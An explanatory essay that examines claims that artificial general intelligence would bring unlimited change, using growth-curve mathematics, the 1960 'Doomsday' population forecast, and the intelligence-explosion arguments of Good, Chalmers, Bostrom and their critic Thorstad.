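# Claims that artificial general intelligence would change everything without limit, and how to assess them

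## What it means to say that AGI would change everything without limit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Some mathematicians, engineers and company heads claim that AGI would set off a change in technology and society with no upper bound and no end. They usually call this change "the singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of technical progress nearing a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. For a long time, mainly futurists and science-fiction writers such as Vinge discussed the idea. In 2026, the leaders of several large AI companies began to apply it to the present.

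Some versions of the claim depend on which definition of AGI the writer has in mind. The definition above covers only intellectual work. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a Second Thoughts blog essay, uses a more demanding one, AI that can do "pretty much anything that people can do", including judgement and taste. It lists robots of similar ability as a separate requirement. A system that can design a factory cannot necessarily build one, so claims about material output depend on robots or willing human builders as well as AGI. A system that could do only AI research would not be AGI under either definition, but it might still start the feedback loop on which most versions of the claim rest.

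### What is supposed to grow, and how far

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast a vast but finite increase in machine intelligence in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He set the date of the singularity at 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument, traces the date largely to extrapolated hardware progress, plus a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. Kurzweil put the computing power of one human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains, in round numbers, make 10^26, and a billion times that is 10^35. By his reckoning, the power of information technology was doubling about every year, and thirty doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a billion.

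Whether calculations per second measure intelligence is a separate question. Vinge had already raised it by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. If not, a billionfold gain in calculation could be a much smaller gain in what thinking achieves. Kurzweil's figure has also changed since 2005. Penguin's description of his 2024 sequel still dates the singularity to 2045, and describes it as people connecting their brains to AI and so enhancing their intelligence "a millionfold". That factor is a thousand times smaller than the 2005 one, and it now applies to the intelligence of people connected to AI.

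Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, made a more recent version of the claim. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026, later published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Clark told economists and officials that the singularity "is here". In this version, the pace of scientific and technical progress grows. Clark said only that people will find it hard to keep up, which could mean a pace five times the present one or five million times. The evidence in the lecture includes AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, and researchers at Anthropic who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This is good evidence that progress is speeding up, but it doesn't show whether the speed-up has a limit.

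Others use the word "singularity" even more loosely. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st. Stripe's new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year, and incorporations through its service for founding companies had more than doubled. That growth is striking, but both quantities have an obvious ceiling. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also announced in July that the singularity had arrived. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026), he meant that AI can now improve itself, which is a threshold rather than growth in any quantity.

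### Five readings of "without limit"

At least five different claims travel under the same words:

1. Some quantity becomes infinite at a particular date.
2. Some quantity is finite at every date but grows for ever, and in time passes every level.
3. Some quantity becomes very large, soon enough to matter, and stays below some ceiling.
4. Nobody can foresee the course of events beyond a certain point.
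5. The state of affairs that follows never ends.

The first reading is the mathematical sense of "singularity", in which the growth rate of a quantity goes to infinity, according to *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, an essay from CITP, a Princeton research centre. Economic models can have this property. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Kurzweil's billion belongs to the third reading, and Vinge's singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", is the fourth.

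None of the five implies another. When the first three concern the same quantity, at most one of them can be true. A curve that becomes infinite in 2032 has no value in 2033, so it cannot describe growth that goes on for ever. Growth that goes on for ever can also be very slow. A deposit at 0.1% interest will eventually pass every level, but takes about 700 years to double. Endless growth can even have a ceiling. A quantity that gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, never stops growing, but its total gain never reaches one. A reader of the Second Thoughts essay caught a slip of this kind in discussing its chart of world output, and pointed out that passing any bound eventually is different from passing any bound by 2050.

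How large a change is doesn't determine how well we can foresee it. The balance of a fixed-interest account has no ceiling, but anyone can calculate what it will be in the year 2500. Weather three weeks ahead is unforeseeable even though it stays within familiar bounds. Even a curve that runs to infinity is exactly predictable up to its last moment. Vinge expected the future to become opaque because minds greater than ours would be driving events, as ours drive events that other animals cannot follow. His reason had little to do with the shape of a curve. It is a serious reason, but it doesn't show that the future would be completely unforeseeable, and Vinge went on to discuss what the world after the singularity might be like, including human extinction. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which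 it is "difficult rather than impossible" to see, and expressly not to a point of infinity.

Finally, a change can be permanent without any growth, as the extinction of the dodo was. Conversely, growth need not bring permanent change. Output could rise a thousandfold and collapse a century later, or it could rise for ever under one form of government after another. Kurzweil also claimed permanence when he wrote that human life will be "irreversibly transformed", in the opening chapter of the 2005 book, which the Kurzweil Library reproduces as *The Six Epochs*. In the same chapter he drew the kind of careful distinction that the claim requires, writing that people will be able to live as long as they want, which is "subtly different" from living for ever.

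### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The first two readings turn on the shape of a growth curve, and three shapes cover most of the discussion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets them out with a single equation, in which A is the growing quantity, k a constant, and r a number that fixes how strongly growth feeds on itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A grows. When r is 0, the speed is constant and growth is linear. When r is 1, the speed is proportional to A, so A grows by a constant percentage, which is exponential growth. When r is greater than 1, the percentage rises as A rises, which is hyperbolic growth. In the table, each quantity starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10% a year; the hyperbolic column uses r = 2.

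| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 11 | 22,026 | no value |

The time each doubling takes explains the difference. In the linear column, the first doubling takes ten years, the second twenty, and the third forty. In the exponential column, every doubling takes 6.9 years, so only a finite number of doublings fit into any finite period. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. This infinite series of doublings takes ten years in total, so only the hyperbolic quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. That date, the model's finite-time singularity, is a property of the equation. Halfway to it, the hyperbolic quantity is 2 and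 the exponential one is 1.65, a gap that noisy data could easily hide.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. Ord's example is the equation dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at 2, its first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Because the doubling times keep shrinking, A eventually outgrows every exponential. But they shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so A is still finite at every date. Kurzweil's "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, is of this kind. Evidence that progress is accelerating, even in percentage terms, therefore does not settle whether the best-fitting curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

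### The argument as a chain of premises

Few writers state the whole argument in one place. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. **AGI can do the work of improving AI.** I. J. Good's argument of 1965, that machines would design ever better machines, starts here and is the natural case to test the premise on.
2. **Returns to that work do not fall too fast.** Each improvement may take more effort to find than the last. The question is whether the improved AI supplies the extra effort, and models of AI that speeds up its own research turn on the answer.
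3. **More intelligence yields more of everything else.** Better software has to become more food, medicine, energy and housing. Models of AI and economic growth test this, and so does the historical comparison of AGI with earlier turning points such as the Industrial Revolution.
4. **No physical or mathematical ceiling lies near.** Two cases bear on it: the 1960 forecast that the world's population would become infinite, and the prospect of a robot industry that copies itself until it runs short of matter or energy.
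5. **The result cannot be undone.** The test is the argument about lock-in, a state in which some feature of society persists for a very long time and cannot easily be changed.
6. **So its value outweighs all else.** This is the conclusion, and it depends on how one should reason about stakes that may be infinite.

The first two premises concern speed, the third breadth, the fourth size and the fifth duration. A person can accept the first two and reject the third, because AI research might speed up while drug trials and power stations take as long as ever. None of the first five involves infinity. The fourth is only that no ceiling is near, so there could still be a distant one. If all five are true, the change would be vast and lasting, which combines the third and fifth readings. Getting from there to the "all else" of the sixth premise requires a further assumption about value.

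The length of the chain also lowers the probability that the whole claim is true. If someone gives each of the first five premises an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. These figures are only an illustration. One in three is a very high probability for an event of this size, but it is far from the near-certainty with which some people state the claim.

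### Whether anyone means "infinite"

Defenders complain, mostly fairly, that hardly anyone asserts the infinite change that critics refute. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes the quantity in them will become infinite; researchers typically expect a model to stop matching reality before its singularity. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth rates "will still be finite", though steep enough to look vertical. A September 2026 working paper, whose authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, contains an equation that gives infinite progress in finite time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the working paper treats this as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, an analysis of the feedback loops by the research group Forethought, requires only that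 AI progress become "very fast".

Their second point is that a vast finite change would matter almost as much. Ord makes this precise by supposing that AI capability follows a hyperbola for a while and then levels off many orders of magnitude above where it started. The hyperbola would fit for only a short time but would cover nearly all of the growth, and people living through that growth would gain little from knowing that it had a limit. This seems right for most decisions about the next ten years. A government preparing for research to run ten times faster would have much the same work to do whether the eventual limit was a thousand times the present level or there was no limit.

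A claim that AGI would change everything without limit differs in important ways from a claim that the change would be very large. In a calculation of expected value, which multiplies what each outcome is worth by its probability, an infinite value outweighs every other consideration however improbable it is, while a very large finite value can be outweighed if it is improbable enough. Finite claims are also easier to check. A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* summarises, defined an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years, and 53% of respondents thought it at least as likely as not. Later observers can check that forecast against what happened because it specifies a size and a duration.

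## The 1960 forecast that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, published in the journal *Science* in November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and Heinz von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. The date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The forecast is relevant to AGI because it relied on a feedback loop, in which more people make faster population growth possible, and some arguments about AI rely on a loop of nearly the same form.

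### A growth rate that rises with the population

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food and space until their number levels off. In the standard equation for this, the logistic, the growth rate falls as the population rises. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the human growth rate might rise with population instead, because people can communicate and so form coalitions. In the limit, the whole population would act as a single player in a game against nature. Each new member would make the coalition more capable, so a large population could grow at a higher percentage rate than a small one.

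To express this, they let the growth rate rise with a power of the population, N, and solved the resulting equation:

growth rate of N = aN^(1/p), which gives N = K / (T − t)^p

Here t is the date, T is the date at which N becomes infinite, and a, p and K are constants. They then collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, left out any that seemed merely to repeat another, and looked for the constants that fitted best. The result was:

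N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, a very good fit for figures reaching back to antiquity. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne, with the formula and the evidence of his own day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards and found that the first human being would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They remarked that the assumption about communication is meaningless that far back. The close fit over two thousand years did not make the formula valid outside that period, as their backward calculation showed for the distant past.

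### The date and its error margin

The exact day was a joke. The fitted value, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that the paper gives an error of plus or minus five and a half years, so the singularity could have come between the spring of 2021 and the spring of 2032. Even with the date moved to the late end of that range, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real number.

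It is less clear how far the authors believed their own forecast. In 1960, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says he meant it tongue-in-cheek. By this account, the paper was meant to show that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that adapts, and that people should curb population growth before natural limits did. Much in the paper supports Rocha. The subtitle contains an "if", and the last page proposes a "peoplo-stat", a kind of population thermostat that would hold families to just above two children. But the authors also concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations, whose descendants would be "squeezed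 to death" instead of starving. It seems fairest to read the paper as a conditional projection with a serious warning. Its value as a test case doesn't depend on the authors' sincerity, because the formula gives definite predictions either way.

### How the formula did

The forecast did well for its first thirty years. The table compares it with the dates at which the population reached each billion, from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and with the World Bank figure for 2023 used in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). The growth columns show the average yearly rate since the row above.

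| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The formula underestimated the world's population until the 1990s. Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987 (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to become less accurate at about that time. Its error then grew quickly. The formula gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were just over 6 billion people, and 27 billion for 2020, when there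 were fewer than 8 billion. For the first day of 2026 it gives 205 billion.

The break appears much earlier in the growth columns than in the totals. Johansen and Sornette put the peak of the real growth rate at 2.1% a year, in 1970, but the formula required the rate to keep rising. Between 1974 and 1987 the population was already growing more slowly than the formula required, but it had run ahead of the curve, which took years to catch up. Somebody who compared only the totals in 1987 would have concluded that the formula still worked, since it was only about 7% too low, even though the mechanism behind it had stopped working nearly two decades earlier.

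This also explains a disagreement over when the old pattern ended. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, plotted the growth rate against the population and found that the rate rose with population, on average, for 12,000 years, then began to fall in the mid-1960s. Yakovenko, who used total population, dates the end of the pattern to after 2000. Both can be right about what they measured, but the growth rate is the better guide to whether a feedback loop is still running.

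### Objections in the 1960s and after

Demographers disliked the 1960 paper from the start. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, report that critics attacked the 1960 paper's exotic prediction, its "suspicious simplicity" and its lack of a supporting model. As more population data appeared, other researchers obtained different exponents, from 0.7 to 1. The complaint about simplicity was weak, since many good laws are simple, but the lack of a model was a real fault. Von Foerster and colleagues had a story about coalitions, but their equation did not represent births, deaths or the reasons people have children, so it could not account for changes in them.

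Demographers had an account of those reasons. *Environmental Malthusianism and demography* (Merchant, 2022) describes how they built their forecasts from birth and death rates at each age, and how a group at Princeton set out the theory of the "demographic transition" in the early 1940s. According to this theory, modernisation first lowers death rates, which makes the population grow, and later leads people to want small families, which stops the growth. Demographers had therefore published the main reason for the formula's failure about fifteen years before the formula appeared.

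Still, a reader in 1960 could reasonably have found the choice hard, because the formula's rivals had failed too. In the 1930s, demographers warned that the populations of the United States and Western Europe might soon shrink. The biologist Raymond Pearl and others had fitted logistic curves to population data and predicted one ceiling after another. As Lehman and colleagues recount, the world's population passed each of them without slowing. For three decades, a curve with no ceiling gave much better predictions.

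### Why the feedback stopped

A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Johansen and Sornette set out, makes the loop explicit and shows where it could break. It has three assumptions:

1. Output depends on the number of people, L, and on the state of technology, A.
2. Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, since more people have more ideas and everyone can use them.
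3. Output per person stays at subsistence level, because any surplus goes into raising more children.

The third assumption is that when technology improves, L rises until each person is back at subsistence. The growth rate of L is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of A, which is proportional to L by the second assumption. So the growth rate of L is proportional to L itself, or dL/dt = cL² for some constant c, which is almost exactly the 1960 formula. Kremer also found that growth rates had risen roughly in line with population in estimates going back a million years.

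The third assumption failed. As people grew richer, they had fewer children instead of more, and the surplus went into higher incomes. Lehman and colleagues link the turn in the 1960s to several changes in women's lives. Medicine and sanitation had cut child deaths, so women no longer needed many births to raise a family, and new contraceptives let them have fewer. Paid work made frequent births harder to manage, and the growing importance of education gave people a reason to start families later. Fertility then fell further than the usual account of the demographic transition had led people to expect. Birth rates kept declining for half a century, even after they had made up for the fall in deaths.

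Cohen criticises von Foerster for making no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. This is slightly unfair to von Foerster, whose paper ended by urging people to do so, but it is correct about the formula. Even without that choice, the formula could not have held to the end. If a quarter of all people were women of childbearing age, each had a baby every year, and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. From late 2022 onwards, the formula required faster growth than that. Human decisions stopped the loop long before it reached this biological limit.

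### Later curves and later dates

Researchers have continued to fit hyperbolas to human history. Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and plotted one divided by the population, which falls along a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. The singularity is the date at which that line reaches zero. From about 1700 to 2000 the points fall close to a line that would reach zero in 2030, near the 2026 date forecast in 1960. After 2000 they bend away from it and never reach zero. Before 1700 they lie on a different and much flatter line. Population growth was close to exponential until about 3000 BCE and only slightly faster than exponential from then until around 1693, when its speed roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes this change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If this is right, the single law that von Foerster and colleagues saw in two thousand years of data was two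 different patterns, and only the last three centuries supported their date.

Yakovenko then bends the hyperbola over at the top and forecasts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. There is good reason to be wary of the earlier date because, like the 1960 forecast, it comes from fitting a curve to past population without modeling births or deaths. The fall would require deaths to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year for 32 years, and the curve can't be used to check whether that is plausible.

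Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to world population, to estimates of world economic output since the year 0, and to stock-market indices, and concluded that all were heading for a singularity in 2052, plus or minus 10 years. The data fix that date only loosely. Curves with the date set at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all captured the acceleration in population. When they estimated the date from the data instead, it came out at about 2078. Adding regular oscillations around the trend gave two solutions, 2056 and 2079. They settled on 2052 only after repeating the better of these two fits on versions of the data with a few points added or removed.

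They thought a singularity in the equation marks an abrupt change to a new regime, not a point at which anything becomes infinite. Friction and the finite size of the Earth keep growth from following the equation all the way to the singularity, so they read the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the change has begun. Something like this happens in physical systems, such as a coin that spins ever faster as it settles on a table and then stops. As an argument about history, however, it is very hard to test, because both the acceleration before 1970 and the deceleration afterwards count in its favour.

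The long-run data are also poor. Precise population figures begin only around 1950. Johansen and Sornette note that the statistics for past centuries all come from statistical models, so fitting a smooth curve to them may partly recover the curve someone else used to fill the gaps. Estimates of ancient economic output are even less reliable, and very different models can fit them. Johansen and Sornette report that the economist Robin Hanson could account for the same output figures with three exponential eras, of hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson also plotted the figures against a singularity in 2050 and got a reasonably straight line.

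A hyperbola gives a date for the change, but a series of exponential eras does not, because the curve of one era doesn't show when the next will start. Another jump like the last two is still possible under that second reading, and it would make the economy grow faster than anyone alive has experienced. A few dozen uncertain numbers are not enough to determine which description is better.

### Whether AI could restart the loop

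One argument that AI could cause explosive growth starts from why the 1960 forecast failed. For most of history, extra output supported more people, some of whom had new ideas, which raised output further. The industrial economy turned extra output into machines instead. A tractor does the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything, so extra output did less to produce new ideas, just as people began to have smaller families. According to the argument, AI that can do research would restore the link between output and new ideas. A society could spend its surplus on more artificial researchers, whose discoveries would produce a larger surplus, and growth could become hyperbolic again until something else limited it.

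The mathematics is nearly the same as Kremer's. Suppose that a fixed share of output pays for AI researchers at a fixed price each, that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to their number, and that output rises in proportion to technology. Then the growth rate of technology is proportional to its level, and the curve again reaches infinity at a finite date. This requires only that money can buy AI researchers in quantity, even if they are not much more intelligent than people. Since family sizes declined, money can no longer increase the number of human researchers in the same way.

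The new loop would lack some of the old one's weaknesses. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a program as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Richer societies wanted fewer children, but there is no obvious reason why they would want fewer artificial researchers. But each assumption in the new model could fail, as the third did in Kremer's. The price of an AI researcher would not stay fixed if chips or electricity became scarce. Owners might spend their gains on something other than research, and governments might limit how fast the systems multiply. If each discovery takes more effort than the last, technology may not improve in proportion to the number of researchers, and growth that looks explosive can slow.

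The formula's history therefore gives only limited support to either side. Its long, close fit to the past did not show that the mechanism behind it would last, so ten thousand years of accelerating growth are not enough to support a forecast about AI. That record is some evidence that more minds once meant faster progress, but population figures cannot show whether AI systems can take the place of those minds. One failed forecast also does not show that every such mechanism fails. The loop in the 1960 forecast stopped for a particular reason, and a critic who uses it against the AI argument has to name a comparable reason that applies to machines.

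Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find that the 1960 formula describes population growth very well for the first 290 years of the industrial era, before a reversal that has lasted six decades. They suggest that AI may follow the same course, with general constraints preventing any singularity. They are very probably right that AI will not reach infinity. But the analogy gives no estimate of how far growth would go before the constraints took hold, and constraints can arrive late. By Yakovenko's figures, the population grew fourteenfold, from 0.58 billion when the hyperbolic period began around 1693 to 8.06 billion in 2023, although the curve never came near its singularity.

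## The argument that machines would design ever better machines

The statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to surpass people would go on to design machines better than themselves. This is a stronger claim than the argument for growth driven by artificial researchers, which requires only that machines match people. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow. The better-known version is a short passage in his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which introduced the term "intelligence explosion".

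### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

Good left some steps of his argument unstated, and Chalmers (2010) supplied them in *The Singularity*. The full argument is as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
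4. If people designed that machine, it could therefore design one better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and to every one after it.
6. So intelligence "explodes" and leaves people far behind.

The first five steps specify that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much or how soon. Good's sixth step requires the unstated premise that each gain in intelligence produces another that is at least as large and takes no longer to arrive.

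Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the successor manages only a 5% improvement, the next 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the series is more than about 21% better than the first. Longer design times can limit progress as much as shrinking improvements. If every successor is 10% better than the last, but the first takes a year to design and each one after that takes twice as long as the one before, only six are finished in the first century, and the sixth is 77% better than the original machine. A steady gain of 10% every year would multiply intelligence by almost 14,000 over the same century.

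Even the steady case gives only exponential growth, which is finite at every date. Ord shows that intelligence can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time, the time from one AI system to its successor, falls rapidly towards zero. The gains must also increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at its tasks. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this definition of recursive self-improvement, which comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A program that gets better at chess every year but no better at writing chess programs does not meet it.

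### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's passage into an argument with separate premises that critics could deny individually. The premises are that machines will match human intelligence within centuries, that within decades of that they will exceed the most intelligent human, and that within further decades they will be as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise allows for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to build the next machine.

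The last step of Chalmers's argument rests on his "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system the first can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the second can design. This supplies the part of Good's missing premise about the size of the gains. To account for their timing, he adds that the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains.

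Chalmers also describes a separate "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. He does not expect this to continue without limit, since physics restricts both speed and intelligence, but he thinks both could go far beyond the human level.

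The argument doesn't need the proportionality thesis to hold forever. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each generation gains 10%, 49 generations are enough. Chalmers could also restrict the thesis to one suitable type of system. But he gives only two sentences of evidence for it. He suggests that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%, and points out that a relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

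The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument defines each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether there is always a next generation that much better. Chalmers accepted that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on this question, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky's report, which also starts from Good's passage, likewise treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

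Chalmers relayed a parody that shows why the thesis needs its own evidence. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, because a pupil's brain limits what even a perfect teacher can achieve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who accepts the original has to show that machine design would not soon reach a similar limit.

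### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in terms of rates in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives his equation as:

rate of change in intelligence = design effort / resistance to improvement

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean design effort weighted by its quality, and "recalcitrance" to mean the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. He supposes that a system twice as intelligent supplies twice as much optimization power. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is then exponential. To get faster growth, he assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent is also twice as easy to improve. Together, the two assumptions make growth hyperbolic.

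In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The following equation reproduces those figures to within a tenth of a month, if intelligence, I, starts at 1 and t is the time in months:

dI/dt = (0.693/18) × I × (1 + I)

Inside the brackets, the 1 is a constant effort by human designers, and the I is the machine's effort, which starts equal to theirs. The I outside the brackets comes from falling resistance. Without the machine's help, the human designers would double its intelligence every 18 months. With its help, its intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. If resistance stayed at its starting level, the machine would be only three times as intelligent after that time.

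Bostrom based the assumption of falling resistance on Moore's law, the long-running trend of computer chips doubling in capacity about every two years. He supposed that, with software advances included, systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant design effort. If constant effort brings constant percentage gains, each further unit of capacity must be easier to add than the last. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose enormously and that doubling hardware capacity does not double intelligence.

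Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low resistance do not supply the missing evidence. He suggested that engineers could quickly streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, and that a system could learn from a much larger library or run on more hardware. Thorstad finds all this plausible but sees no reason why the gains would continue through many rounds. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap. Thorstad replies, fairly, that this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

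### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours.

His first reason is that the burden of proof lies with those who make the claim. Growth of this kind is so unusual that the claim starts with a low probability, and showing that such growth is possible does little to raise it. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of the paper, replied that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so more such growth would not be extraordinary. This is a reasonable point about the starting probability, but the 1960 population forecast had a similar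 record behind it and still failed, so the burden of proof remains.

Second, good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

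The third reason is that weak links, which Thorstad calls bottlenecks, can hold back a whole process. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time cannot be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, even if the rest shrinks to zero. Better hardware also depends on mines, factories and power stations, and nobody could make all of them a thousand times more efficient overnight. The fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and denser circuits are harder to cool.

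Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

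### Local evidence for a claim about many generations

Thorstad's main objection to Chalmers is that the proportionality thesis is a general claim, and a single example like Turing's cannot show that the thesis holds over many rounds of self-improvement. The example also comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept that the thesis held in Turing's time and still deny that it will hold later.

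He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

The charge succeeds against the Turing example. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only over a limited range, but with 10% gains that range covers dozens of generations, and his one example comes before the first. Thorstad's own evidence is better in this respect, because the chip figures cover four decades in which capacity doubled about twenty times. But those figures come from human researchers improving chips, and the results could differ for another kind of researcher or problem.

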